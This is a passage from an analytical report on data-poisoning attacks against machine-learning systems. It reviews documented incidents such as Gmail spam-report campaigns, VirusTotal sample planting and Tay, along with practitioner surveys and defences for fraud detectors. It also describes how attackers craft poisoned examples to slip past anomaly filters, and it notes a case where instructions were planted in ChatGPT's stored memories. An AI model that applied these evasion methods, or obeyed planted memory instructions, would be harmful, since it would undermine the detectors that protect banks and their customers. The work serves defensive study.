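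A film with few ratings is vulnerable to poisoning in the same way as a payment pattern with few genuine examples. Fraud detectors have some such patterns, but most items in a large catalogue are rarely used. Someone attacking a recommender system usually wants to promote one of these items, whereas a fraudster has to find a gap in the detector's data.

An attack costs almost nothing if the service counts views, more if it counts accounts, and the most if it counts purchases. The 0.05% attack would take 500 accounts on a platform with a million users, if the result carries over from data sets with at most 32,000 users. Mao and colleagues didn't test whether those accounts would get past registration checks and bot detection. Fans already have accounts, so they avoid the cost of setting them up, but they have to find one another and agree on a song.

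## What has been observed in deployed systems

A report of an attack on a live service may leave out whether the model changed. Readers can judge such a report by asking whether someone tried to poison the model, whether their data entered its training set, whether the model changed as a result, and who is making these claims.

| Case | Attempt? | Entered training? | Model changed? | Who says so? |
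|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail's spam filter, 2017–18 | Yes, at least four | Not stated | Not stated | A Google researcher |
| Ransomware variants on VirusTotal, 2020 | Possibly, motive unknown | Yes, according to one report | Not shown | McAfee, through a public catalogue |
| Printer code at Microsoft, 2013 | Yes | Microsoft had accepted an altered file as malware | The product's answers changed, but it may not have learned them | Microsoft's head of anti-malware research |
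| Kaspersky's alleged sabotage of rivals, said to have peaked in 2009–13 | Alleged and denied | Alleged | Alleged | Two anonymous former employees |
| Microsoft's chatbot Tay, 2016 | Yes | Yes, according to the same catalogue | Its replies became abusive, but it had no decision boundary | Microsoft, through the catalogue |

### False reports at Gmail

Gmail users can mark a message as not spam, and spammers with Gmail accounts can do the same with their own mail. Google's Elie Bursztein reports in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge amounts of spam as legitimate to mislead the filter. Google saw at least four large attempts to do this between late November 2017 and early 2018.

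Such reports could strongly affect a model trained on them without verification, because a spammer's message can receive the label the attacker wants even if the filter catches it, whereas a fraudster's payment has to get past the filter first.

Bursztein doesn't say how many of the reports entered the training data, or whether Gmail delivered more spam afterwards. Google may have discarded the reports. They could also have shifted one model without much effect on users, because Gmail combined a linear classifier, a neural network, a reputation system and other checks. Google can see which accounts file reports and when, so it is in a good position to know that the attempts took place, but only Google could say whether they worked.

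Bursztein also describes how, in 2017, a group from the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in Google's and Apple's app stores. The campaign would count as poisoning only if a store trained a model on those ratings, which Bursztein doesn't discuss. A store that ranks apps by average rating would move the app down without training a model. The clearest evidence that outsiders have changed live recommendations is still the 2017 experiment with false visits to YouTube and four other sites.

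### Ransomware variants on VirusTotal

Antivirus companies exchange suspicious files and verdicts through VirusTotal, so one uploaded file can reach many companies' training data. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists a 2020 incident on VirusTotal. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and found that someone had uploaded many samples of it within a short time. The samples shared 74% to 98% of their code and had all been compiled at the same moment. The uploader had made them from one original with a tool that rewrites a program's code.

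According to the catalogue, the variants poisoned the data that models use to recognize the ransomware family, and several antivirus companies began to classify the variants as that ransomware even though most of them wouldn't run. The entry doesn't identify a culprit or cite a published analysis. AVID (2023), another public database, also has an entry on the incident, but it repeats the description and credits McAfee, so it is not an independent source.

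The companies' verdicts don't prove that any model changed, because a good detector should recognize a file that shares most of its code with known ransomware, even if it has never seen that file. If a model's boundary had shifted, the detector would treat other files differently. It might flag harmless programs, for example, or miss real ransomware, but the catalogue contains no reports of either. The uploader's aim is also unknown. Someone testing whether disguised ransomware could get past antivirus products might have uploaded the same files, which would have been an attempt at evasion.

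In a later experiment with a related method, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues inserted tiny malicious patterns into harmless Android apps, which led antivirus products to label the apps malicious. A malware detector trained on those labels would learn from false data. The experiment makes poisoning through VirusTotal more plausible, but it isn't evidence that anyone did it in 2020.

### The printer code that looked like malware

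In March 2013, many Microsoft customers complained that the company's antivirus program had quarantined code for their printers. Dennis Batchelder, who directed Microsoft's anti-malware research, took about six hours to find the cause. His account appears in a 2015 Reuters investigation, which iTnews republished as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*. Someone had inserted bad code into a legitimate printer file. Microsoft had ruled the altered file malicious, and its program then quarantined the genuine one because the two looked similar. Over the following months, Batchelder's team found thousands of good files that someone had altered to look bad.

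This case comes closest to confirmed poisoning of a deployed classifier. A named Microsoft employee says that someone planted the files, that Microsoft accepted one as malware, and that its program then misclassified a different file. An evasion attack would have changed the result only for the altered file. The case also resembles clean-label poisoning, because a careful reviewer who found the bad code would have agreed that the altered file was malicious.

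It is unclear from Batchelder's account how the program compared files. If it had learned from examples, the altered file moved its decision boundary. It may instead have matched files against a list of known malware, in which case the attacker corrupted the list and no learned model was involved. Customers' printer code was quarantined either way.

Other companies had similar trouble. Avast found altered network drivers, with duplicates for different language versions. AVG's former chief technology officer said bad samples had arrived in waves, usually four a year for about four years, with the last in early 2013. None of the companies identified the sender.

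Two former employees of Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, told Reuters that the company had run such attacks for more than ten years. According to them, its researchers spent weeks or months working out how rivals' products detected malware, then altered common files and sent them to VirusTotal anonymously. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets and said the attacks peaked between 2009 and 2013. They also said the company's co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, had ordered some of the attacks to punish smaller rivals he believed were copying his software.

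Kaspersky Lab strongly denied this. It said it had been a victim in November 2012, when an unknown party tricked it into flagging files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam. Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the printer case. Avast's chief operating officer suspected skilled malware writers who wanted to have some fun tricking the industry. Named executives at several companies provide good evidence that the attacks happened, but the claim that Kaspersky was behind them rests on two anonymous sources.

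Kaspersky did openly run one test of its rivals. It presented the results in January 2010, after VirusTotal had been told that Kaspersky considered ten harmless files malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had declared all ten dangerous. (The Reuters text says that Kaspersky created the files, whereas KrebsOnSecurity (2015) attributes them to a German computer magazine.)

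Boris Sharov, the head of the rival Russian company Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity about a similar test. Dr.Web sent slightly modified harmless files to testing laboratories and told them the files were clean. Seven antivirus products flagged the files anyway, and a week later half of the products did, although Dr.Web's own never had. Sharov concluded that many companies were following others. If he is right, an attacker who tricks one respected company into mislabeling a file can spread the false label to several more.

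### Why Tay is a different kind of case

Writers on poisoning often cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within 24 hours. According to MITRE ATLAS, a coordinated group from 4chan fed it racist and offensive language, partly through a command that made it repeat whatever they typed. The catalogue also reports that Tay used its conversations as training data and later produced such language unprompted to other users. This suggests poisoning, whereas repeating text on command requires no learning. Tay generated replies rather than classifying inputs, so its failure is not evidence of how an attacker might move a fraud detector's decision boundary.

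"Poisoning" has since acquired another meaning. An entry in the catalogue's July 2026 edition describes researchers who used a malicious email or document to plant instructions in ChatGPT's stored memories, and calls those memories "poisoned". The instructions affected later conversations, but the attack didn't retrain the model.

### Fraudsters with good records

The real frauds in MITRE ATLAS include two in which people got past identity checks. In China, two people fooled a tax office's facial recognition with software that animates photographs of faces, and collected $77 million with fake invoices. In the United States, a man wore wigs in photographs for forged driving licences and then in matching selfies. He filed at least 180 false unemployment claims, received at least $3.4 million and went to prison. Both cases are evasion rather than poisoning, because the fraudsters fooled the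 systems without changing them.

A slower kind of fraud looks more like poisoning. In bust-out fraud, a person opens a credit account, repays reliably for months, gets a higher limit, spends all of it and disappears. Similarly, a seller on an online marketplace can complete many small, honest sales, then take money for expensive goods that never arrive.

As with the customer histories in the bank simulation, the good record makes that one account look safe even if the lender never retrains its model, so the fraud can work through evasion alone. The fraud also involves poisoning if the good accounts make the model more lenient towards other accounts.

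Whether fraudulent accounts enter the training data labelled "good" depends on timing. Suppose a lender labels an account "good" after 12 months of repayments and retrains its model every month. A group opens 200 accounts with the same unusual combination of features, repays for 12 months and defaults in month 15. For about three months, the training data contains 200 "good" accounts with those features, and the group may find it easier to open more. Once the lender relabels the accounts as fraud, they make the model stricter. If the group had defaulted in month 8, the accounts would never have been labelled "good".

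A bank or police report is evidence of evasion if it describes only a group's accounts building up a good record before a final theft. To establish poisoning, the report would also have to show that the retrained model was more lenient towards new accounts than it would have been without the group's earlier accounts.

### What practitioners fear and what they have seen

Surveys could reveal attacks that never became public. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organizations, including two banks. They went through a list of attacks on machine learning and asked which would affect the organization most. Poisoning came first with ten votes, ahead of model theft with six. (The published votes add up to 29, although each organization could choose only one attack.)

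The question was about harm, so an organization could choose poisoning even if it considered such an attack unlikely. One security analyst said attacks on machine learning seemed "futuristic" compared with the fraudulent emails and malware that most worried the company. Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft thought the fame of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, might explain the interest in poisoning. A financial technology company told them it feared a similar attack on the tips and products it recommended to customers.

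Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. Of these, 24 (17.3%) said they had encountered a circumvention of their AI-based workflows or systems. Going by the participants' own descriptions, the number is considerably lower.

| What the 24 participants described | Number |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Evasion | 3 |
| Data breaches | 6 |
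| Other security problems, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to tell | 9 |

One of the two poisoning reports said only that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs. In the other, a partner company's employees stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data because they felt threatened by automation. Neither report describes an outsider submitting crafted examples for the model to learn from.

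Another participant described a malware detector that performed worse than its predecessor after a badly configured filter made one family of malware too common in its training data. This can evidently happen without an attacker, so a sudden decline after retraining is weak evidence of poisoning. Two of the three evasion reports may not have involved an attacker either. They concerned image recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

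Two cases among 139 people is 1.4%. Even if the sample were random, the true share could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 5%. It wasn't random, because Grosse and colleagues recruited people through their own contacts, social media and online communities. The sample also included only about seven people from finance and insurance. If one in ten people in that industry had seen a poisoning attack, there would be a 48% chance that none of the seven had.

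The participants were moderately concerned. When asked an open question about their most pressing security challenges, before the survey had described any attack, they mentioned poisoning seven times and issues such as data leaks and safe data sharing 52 times. About 17% thought their AI systems had a high or very high chance of being attacked within 12 months, and about half thought the chance was low or very low. Those who considered poisoning irrelevant most often said that outsiders had no access to their training data.

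Participants who had encountered a circumvention were not significantly more worried about any of the specific attacks than other participants, although they reported more protective measures. Participants who knew more about attacks on machine learning were more concerned. The high vote for poisoning in 2020 may therefore reflect what people had read more than what they had experienced.

A second survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), tested whether researchers' assumptions about attackers match conditions in companies. It asked 271 practitioners who could access their models and data. Access to training data was often limited, and poisoning studies tended to assume that attackers could alter an unrealistically large share of it. But the conditions for poisoning did exist at some companies. The paper also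 mentions earlier reports of poisoning "in the wild", which come from the first survey and so appear to be the two short replies already described.

The usual reason for dismissing poisoning, that attackers can't easily add to the training data, is weaker in fraud detection. A hospital can train a model on data from its own clinical studies, but a bank has to train its model on payments, which anyone with an account can make. It is harder for an attacker to make enough payments and get them labeled the way the attack requires.

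*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) asked participants whether they had encountered vulnerabilities in their industry projects. A vulnerability is an exploitable weakness, so a "yes" doesn't mean that anyone had attacked the system, and the answers aren't comparable with the 17.3% from 2022. A background in machine learning alone did not correlate with concern about its security.

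### Why there may be no public case at a bank

No confirmed poisoning of a bank's or payment company's fraud model appears to be public. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, takes its examples of poisoning from research studies. That is only weak evidence that no incidents have occurred, because the survey covered only works that analyse an attack or defence in technical detail, which would exclude a short statement from a bank that someone had poisoned its model.

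Such attacks may simply be rare. A fraudster who can get a payment past the detector already has the money, and the bank simulation gave little reason to think that poisoning would add much. Poisoning also takes time, and the attacker pays for all the planted payments while every other fraudster benefits from the looser boundary. The spammers who targeted Gmail had a much easier method, since reporting a message takes almost no effort or money. Their repeated attempts suggest that organized groups will try to poison a model when labels are that easy to supply.

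Banks may also fail to notice poisoning. Suppose a bank faces 1,000 attempted frauds a month and misses about 100 of them, a number that often varies by ten through chance alone. Poisoning that raised the share missed from 10% to 11% would add ten more, which would be hard to tell apart from that variation. A larger rise could be mistaken for one of the frequent changes in fraudsters' tactics. The planted payments are also hard to find, because they keep the label "allowed" only if nobody has recognized them as fraud.

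The third explanation is secrecy. A bank that announced an attack would worry its customers and might show other criminals what works. Outsiders can't check because financial data and systems are proprietary, as Zeng and colleagues note. One person invited to Grosse and colleagues' first survey declined, citing confidentiality. Several antivirus executives did discuss the altered files with Reuters under their own names, although their companies also had reputations to protect. But a bank's customers can't see its classifier's decision boundary move, while the antivirus companies' customers had already seen some of the false alarms.

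Banks can keep secret only the cases they have noticed, so secrecy is probably a smaller reason for the lack of reports than rarity or failure to notice. Those two are harder to tell apart, because either would produce the same lack of reports. Criminal investigations could help distinguish them. If police seized a fraud group's records, the bank could identify all of the group's payments, including those that nobody had disputed. It could then remove them from an old training set, retrain the model and see whether the model's decisions on other customers' payments changed.

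## Tests of defences

The best time to stop a planted example is before it enters the training data, because there is then nothing to undo. How much a service can do at that point depends on how people join it and what they submit.

### Limits on who can supply examples

A service can cap the number of training examples it takes from each account. In Lam and Riedl's experiment, 100 invented users supplied about a quarter of all ratings. A cap of 100 ratings per user would have cut their share to a few percent, but it would also have discarded many ratings from the most active real users. It might not have stopped the attack, since a profile with 100 ratings can still resemble a real person's.

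A cap does not stop the simulated attack on the Italian bank. With limited knowledge, the fraudster planted only about two to four payments per customer over two months, and no bank could set a limit that low for honest customers.

A service can also make accounts more expensive to open. Suppose an attacker needs 500 accounts to promote a book. At €1 each, the attack costs €500. If the service checks identity documents and a usable false identity costs €40, the attack costs €20,000. Some honest newcomers will give up during the check, however, and the measure fails against anyone who uses existing accounts, such as a thief with stolen bank logins or a group of real fans.

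Provenance records, which show where each example came from, stop few attacks by themselves, but several later defences depend on them. The records need to show who submitted each example, when, and who or what labelled it. With them, an antivirus company could see, for example, that five matching verdicts on a file all trace back to one competitor.

Provenance matters even more for tabular foundation models that read their examples from a live table, where an attacker can delete a false row after the prediction. Alparslan recommends logging the rows behind every prediction, because the log may be the only evidence left, and suggests that logging could also deter people who know they can be traced. Alparslan also recommends letting only those who record cases write to the table. That would keep out most employees, but not a dishonest one who records cases.

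### Waiting for labels to settle

A payment that nobody has disputed yet may still be fraudulent, so the detector's owner can wait before training on it as "allowed". Suppose customers report 50% of the frauds that the detector missed within 10 days, 90% within 30 days and 99% within 120 days. Of 60 planted payments, about 30 would still have the false label after 10 days, 6 after 30 days and probably none or one after 120 days. But with a 120-day wait, the model would learn about changes in honest customers' behaviour four months late.

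The owner could use confirmed frauds immediately and hold back only the payments labelled "allowed". The model would then learn new fraud tactics quickly, but its most recent data would contain only frauds. If 300 frauds from the past month enter the training set without the 300,000 honest payments from the same month, a popular new shop might appear in the data only in fraudulent payments. The model could then start blocking the shop's honest customers.

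Waiting for disputes does not protect a bank against clean-label poisoning, because an attacker will never dispute a purchase they made with their own card.

### Reviewing a random sample

In the simulation by Paladini and colleagues, nobody ever looks at a planted payment, because staff review only flagged ones. Staff could also check a random sample of accepted payments. If they review 1% and an attacker has planted 60, the chance that at least one planted payment is in the sample is

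1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%

The Italian bank's detectors would have accepted about 160,000 payments during the two-month simulated attack. The table shows what different amounts of review would achieve.

| Share of accepted payments reviewed | Reviews in two months | Chance of catching at least one of 60 | The same, if staff recognize only half of the frauds they see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 45% | 26% |
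| 2% | 3,200 | 70% | 45% |
| 5% | 8,000 | 95% | 78% |

The last column is probably more realistic, because the attacker designs the payments to look like the customer's usual ones. Staff might have to call the customer to be sure. The detectors' false alarms would already give staff between 7,000 and 16,000 payments to check over the same period.

Catching one planted payment is useful mainly because staff can then check the customer's other payments, look for other customers who sent money to the same account, and relabel whatever they find. A 1% review that finds no fraud is weak reassurance. If none of the 1,600 payments reviewed is fraudulent, as many as 300 of the 160,000 could still be, at 95% confidence.

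The bank can improve its chance of detection with the same number of reviews by concentrating them where planted payments are likely to be. Suppose it reviews 5.5% of the tenth of accepted payments with the highest risk scores and 0.5% of the rest, which is still 1% overall. If all 60 planted payments are in that top tenth, the chance of catching at least one rises from 45% to 97%. If none of them are, it falls to 26%. Concentrating on the top tenth is sensible because an attacker who wants to move the decision boundary has good reason to plant payments close to it. The bank should still review some of the rest, or an attacker will learn to plant payments there.

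### Filters for unusual examples

Many defences try to find poisoned examples before training, usually by scoring each example on how unusual it looks and discarding the most unusual ones. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) found that such a filter strongly reduced the damage from attacks that choose examples purely for the harm they do, such as the one by Biggio and colleagues. Those attacks don't try to make the examples look genuine, so many of them are far from any real data.

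The filter was much less effective against an attacker who only changed the labels of genuine examples. This attack does less damage to an unprotected model, but Paudice and colleagues found it more harmful once the owner filtered the data, because the examples themselves were real.

Edge cases that resemble genuine data escape filtering for a similar reason. In the earlier example with two classifiers, the attacker planted payments on the boundary at 2, but about 23 of the 1,000 genuine payments also had scores of 2 or more. A filter that removed every payment scoring 2 or more would catch the planted ones, but it would also discard the genuine payments most useful for placing the boundary.

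The bank simulation included two filters of this type. One compared each payment with its nearest neighbours, and the other used a neural network that learns to reproduce normal payments and does badly on unusual ones. Neither consistently reduced the thefts. Paladini and colleagues had expected this result for frauds that copy each customer's habits.

A filter can also flag examples that are unusually close to their neighbours. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, studied an attack that blends genuine examples of one class and labels the blends as the other class. The poisoned examples form a tight cluster near the middle of the first class. On two image datasets, such a filter found all the poisoned examples and raised no false alarms.

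This success probably wouldn't carry over to a bank. By default, the filter measures an example's average distance to the nearest tenth of the data set, which would be about 47,000 neighbours in a set of more than 470,000 bank payments. Even 79 nearly identical payments planted by the attacker would make up less than 0.2% of those neighbours and hardly affect the average. Another filter by Gulciftci and Gursoy checks whether the most common label changes as it looks further away from an example. Where only 1% of payments are fraudulent, frauds can't make up more than a tenth of such a large neighbourhood, so the most common label would always be "allowed" and the filter would flag nothing.

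Exact copies are easier to find. Alparslan tested a check against the mislabelled copies described earlier. It looks for duplicates of each new row before the model classifies it. The check found every planted copy and raised an alarm for 2% of rows when there was no attack. It would miss a copy with one slightly altered value.

### Attacks designed to pass the filters

A test against an attacker who ignores the filter says little about one who knows it is there. Researchers have tried to beat five common filters at once. The filters looked at

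- how far an example was from the average of its class,
- how far it was from that average along the line joining the two class averages,
- how far it was from its fifth-nearest neighbour,
- how badly a model trained on all the data fitted it, and
- how much of it lay outside the main patterns of variation in the data.

The owner used one of the filters to discard the most suspicious 5% of each class and then trained a linear support vector machine. The filters defeated every older attack in these tests. With 3 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, the new attacks raised the error from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews, whichever filter the owner chose.

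One of the attacks' two main tricks was to put many poisoned examples in the same place. If six identical examples sit far from all the genuine data, each has five neighbours at a distance of zero, so the nearest-neighbour filter does not flag them. For two-class logistic regression and support vector machines, an attacker who repeats just one example per class can produce any model that many different examples could, provided the permitted regions have no gaps or dents.

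The other trick is meant to evade the filter that discards badly fitted examples. The attacker picks a bad model that would still fit the clean data fairly well, then looks for examples that this model fits closely and the current model doesn't. As training moves towards the bad model, the poisoned examples fit better, so the filter is less likely to discard them. Against attacks without this trick, the filter held the error on the Enron emails to 10%.

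The attacker in these tests knew the clean training data, the training method and the emails that would be used to measure the error. When the attacker didn't know the test emails, the best attack still reached 19% error. The filter for badly fitted examples was harder to beat when the owner trained the model slightly differently than the attacker expected. The attacker could also choose labels freely, so a human reviewer might have noticed that many of them were wrong. A bank fraudster has much less control but doesn't need to raise the error on all payments.

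### Correcting labels and rejecting harmful examples

An owner can also keep suspicious examples and correct their labels. A nearest-neighbour method compares each example's label with those of the most similar examples and changes it if most of them are different. For example, if false reports have caused a harmless post to be labelled "blocked", the method can correct the label when most similar posts are labelled "allowed".

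Relabelling payments to match their nearest neighbours can do more harm than good near a fraud detector's boundary. Suppose 30% of the payments in some region are labelled as fraud, and the owner changes any label that at least 6 of the 10 nearest neighbours contradict. If the neighbours' labels are independent, this method would relabel about 85% of the correctly labelled frauds as "allowed" and correct only about 5% of the frauds mislabelled as "allowed". Requiring 8 of 10 would still relabel 38% of the correctly labelled frauds and correct almost none of the mislabelled ones.

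Another method is to train the model with and without each new example, compare the two versions on trusted data, and reject the example if it makes the model worse. Paudice and colleagues note that this works against some attacks but takes a great deal of computation. If training takes one minute, testing 10,000 new examples takes about a week. They also note that the method can give misleading results when there is little data relative to the number of features.

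The result also depends on how the owner counts mistakes. In the nearest-mean example, total errors fell until the boundary reached 2.75, so a test based on total errors would have accepted roughly the first 1,560 planted payments as improvements. If the owner instead counted one missed fraud as equal to 20 wrongly blocked payments, the best boundary would be 2, and any move away from it would count as harm. Even then, a single payment's effect would be too small to measure with a realistic amount of trusted data. Testing new examples in batches, perhaps grouped by account or region, would make their combined effect easier to measure and reduce the computation.

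### Training on simulated frauds

An owner can prepare the model for the payments an attacker is likely to try, instead of searching for poison. Paladini and colleagues developed a defence that does this each time the bank retrains its detector. After training the detector as usual, the defence picks genuine payments at random and turns them into plausible frauds. It keeps the amount and time but changes details such as the receiving account, the internet connection and whether a text message confirmed the payment. In their example, a €3,100 transfer to an Italian account becomes a transfer of the same amount to a Spanish account over a different connection.

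The method keeps only the simulated frauds that the detector wrongly accepts. It puts them into the training set in place of the original payments, labels them as fraud and trains the detector again. The detector therefore learns from attacks that would have worked, before anyone tries them.

The table shows the average amounts that the attacker stole from 30 customers with and without this defence, when the bank retrained every two weeks.

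| Detector | Limited knowledge, no defence | Limited knowledge, with defence | Full knowledge, no defence | Full knowledge, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | €172,000 | €700 | €424,000 | €102,000 |
| Support vector machine | €271,000 | €31,000 | €920,000 | €247,000 |
| Random forest | €68,000 | €9,000 | €294,000 | €89,000 |
| Logistic regression | €286,000 | €75,000 | €673,000 | €295,000 |
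| Neural network | €272,000 | €106,000 | €502,000 | €326,000 |
| Active learning system | €55,000 | €37,000 | €274,000 | €207,000 |

The active learning system gained the least. When a black-box attacker used the conservative strategy against it, the average theft rose by 31.89%, from €46,622 to €61,491, although the paper's introduction gives this figure as the smallest reduction in losses. The smallest actual reduction against an attacker with limited knowledge was 12.84%, also for this system. With weekly retraining, some of its losses rose by up to 38.70%.

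These increases may be due to chance. Paladini and colleagues saw similar swings when they tested the ineffective filters, and attributed them to the choice of victims. Most of the reductions for the other five detectors are too large to explain this way. The active learning system might also benefit less because one of its two models ignores labels, and a detector learns from simulated frauds mainly through their labels.

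The defence worked mostly by stopping the attacker's first attempts. Against attackers with limited knowledge, the median detection came about three days into the attack, well before the model was first retrained and could have learned from any planted payments. Blocking these attempts at evasion also prevented poisoning, because a blocked fraud never enters the training set as "allowed". The defence was less successful against attackers who got through. They planted fewer payments and stole less than without the defence, but in some tests their thefts grew faster from week to week.

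A standard version of the same idea trains a neural network on examples with many tiny changes in the direction that most increases its loss. This made little difference. Average thefts rose by 13% in the black-box tests and fell by 4% and 6% in the other two. The simulated frauds probably worked better because they changed the details that a real fraudster has to change.

The defence assumes that the bank starts with clean data and knows roughly how the attacker operates, which limits how far the results apply. The simulated frauds imitate a thief who logs in from another device, but a thief who hijacks the customer's own session would leave the connection unchanged. Paladini and colleagues also chose the number of simulated frauds for each detector by testing on frauds from their own earlier attacks. A real bank wouldn't have those, so it might get worse results. They did not test an attacker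 who changes tactics in response to the defence, and even the attacker with full knowledge kept to the same basic method.

### What the extra false alarms cost

The defence increased false positives by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector. An increase is expected because some honest customers send money to a new account from a new device, and the training set now contains similar payments labelled "fraud".

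XGBoost would have raised about 8,500 false alarms in the two months of the attack. An increase in that range would add 1,100 to 7,000 more. The defence prevented about €172,000 in thefts over that time, so even with 7,000 extra alarms it would pay for itself if each one cost the bank less than about €25.

That assumes an attack is under way. A bank that faced one such attack every ten years would pay for the extra alarms in all 60 two-month periods but save the €172,000 only once. At the upper end, the defence would then be worth having only if each alarm cost less than about 41 cents, which is unlikely if a person has to look at the payment. A bank that expects few attacks might do better to test the method on past data and keep it ready.

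Stronger regularization generally made the attacks on the Enron filters more damaging, even though it limits how much any one training example can change the weights. A heavily regularized model can't fit a small group of poisoned examples and still fit the clean ones, so fitting the poison lowers its accuracy on other inputs.

### Testing the new model before release

An owner can catch poisoning after training by comparing the new model with the previous one on a fixed set of trusted cases. The comparison is most sensitive when it focuses on cases where the models disagree. Suppose both models classify 1,000 known frauds. The old model catches 12 that the new one misses, and the new model catches 2 that the old one missed. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time.

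Overall accuracy is a poor warning sign of poisoning. In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) studied a network-attack detector that retrains on a store of old examples at every update so that it doesn't forget earlier kinds of attack. They poisoned between 1% and 10% of that store. Changing labels cut accuracy from over 99% to below 1%, which any owner would notice. A backdoor triggered by the timing of data packets left accuracy above 97%, yet the attack succeeded on 95% to 100% of the traffic that carried the trigger.

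The attacker in that experiment could alter stored training data, which few outsiders can do. But stored data is an attractive target because the model learns from the same poisoned examples at every update. Owners need to protect it as carefully as new submissions.

Testing each group of inputs separately can reveal damage that the overall figure hides. In the earlier example, where 1,000 of a million payments were gift-card frauds, a random test set of 10,000 payments would contain about 10 of these frauds. If the model started missing 50% of them instead of 10%, the expected number of misses would rise only from 1 to 5. In a separate test of 100 gift-card frauds, misses would rise from about 10 to 50, which is hard to overlook.

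The owner has to guess which groups an attacker will choose, and testing more groups produces more false alarms. With 200 groups and a 1% chance of a false alarm in each, an average of two groups would be flagged wrongly after each retraining. A backdoor is even harder to find this way, because the owner doesn't know the trigger and the test set may contain no examples of it.

Comparing each model only with the one before it also misses slow attacks. Suppose the owner in the nearest-mean example retrained after every 100 planted payments. The first round would raise the share of missed frauds from 2.3% to 2.8%, a change that could easily go undetected with a test set of 1,000 frauds. After about thirty rounds, the share would be 16%. A comparison with a model from several months earlier would show the shift, but honest changes in customers' behaviour would also make the two models differ,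 and the trusted cases become outdated as fraudsters change tactics.

### Rolling back and unlearning

If a test reveals a problem, the quickest response is to restore an earlier model. This works only if the owner has kept one from before the attack, and it discards everything the model has learned since. The planted examples also remain in the training data, so the next retraining would bring the problem back unless the owner finds and removes them. Provenance records can help the owner identify those examples.

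The surest way to remove the influence of planted payments is to retrain from scratch without them. With the voting method described earlier, 60 planted payments can have reached at most 60 of the 1,000 models, so the owner needs to retrain only those. With a tabular foundation model, the owner just has to delete the planted payments from the context.

Large models take a long time to retrain, so researchers have proposed faster methods, known as machine unlearning, that adjust the existing model as if it had never seen certain examples. One approach runs the influence formula in reverse. We can test it on the earlier example of a region with 16 past payments, half of them fraudulent, where ten planted payments lowered the estimated fraud probability from 50% to 33%.

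| Method of removing the ten payments | Estimated fraud probability |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Influence formula, using the Hessian of the poisoned data | 45% |
| The same, with the Hessian recalculated for the remaining data | 51% |
| Training again without them | 50% |

The simplest version leaves nearly a third of the damage in place. The better version comes close to removing all of it because this model has only one changing weight and a bowl-shaped loss. The influence formula is less reliable for neural networks, so an owner who uses a fast method on one should test the result on the inputs the attacker targeted. The method has failed if the model still treats those inputs differently from a model trained without the poison, which can be a small one trained for comparison.

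Even perfect unlearning removes only the examples the owner has identified. In the earlier case where 50 planted examples led a model to block 2,000 honest customers, deleting the 50 examples wouldn't show how the 2,000 blocked payments would have turned out. To collect the missing evidence, the owner would have to let similar payments through for a while, under closer review.
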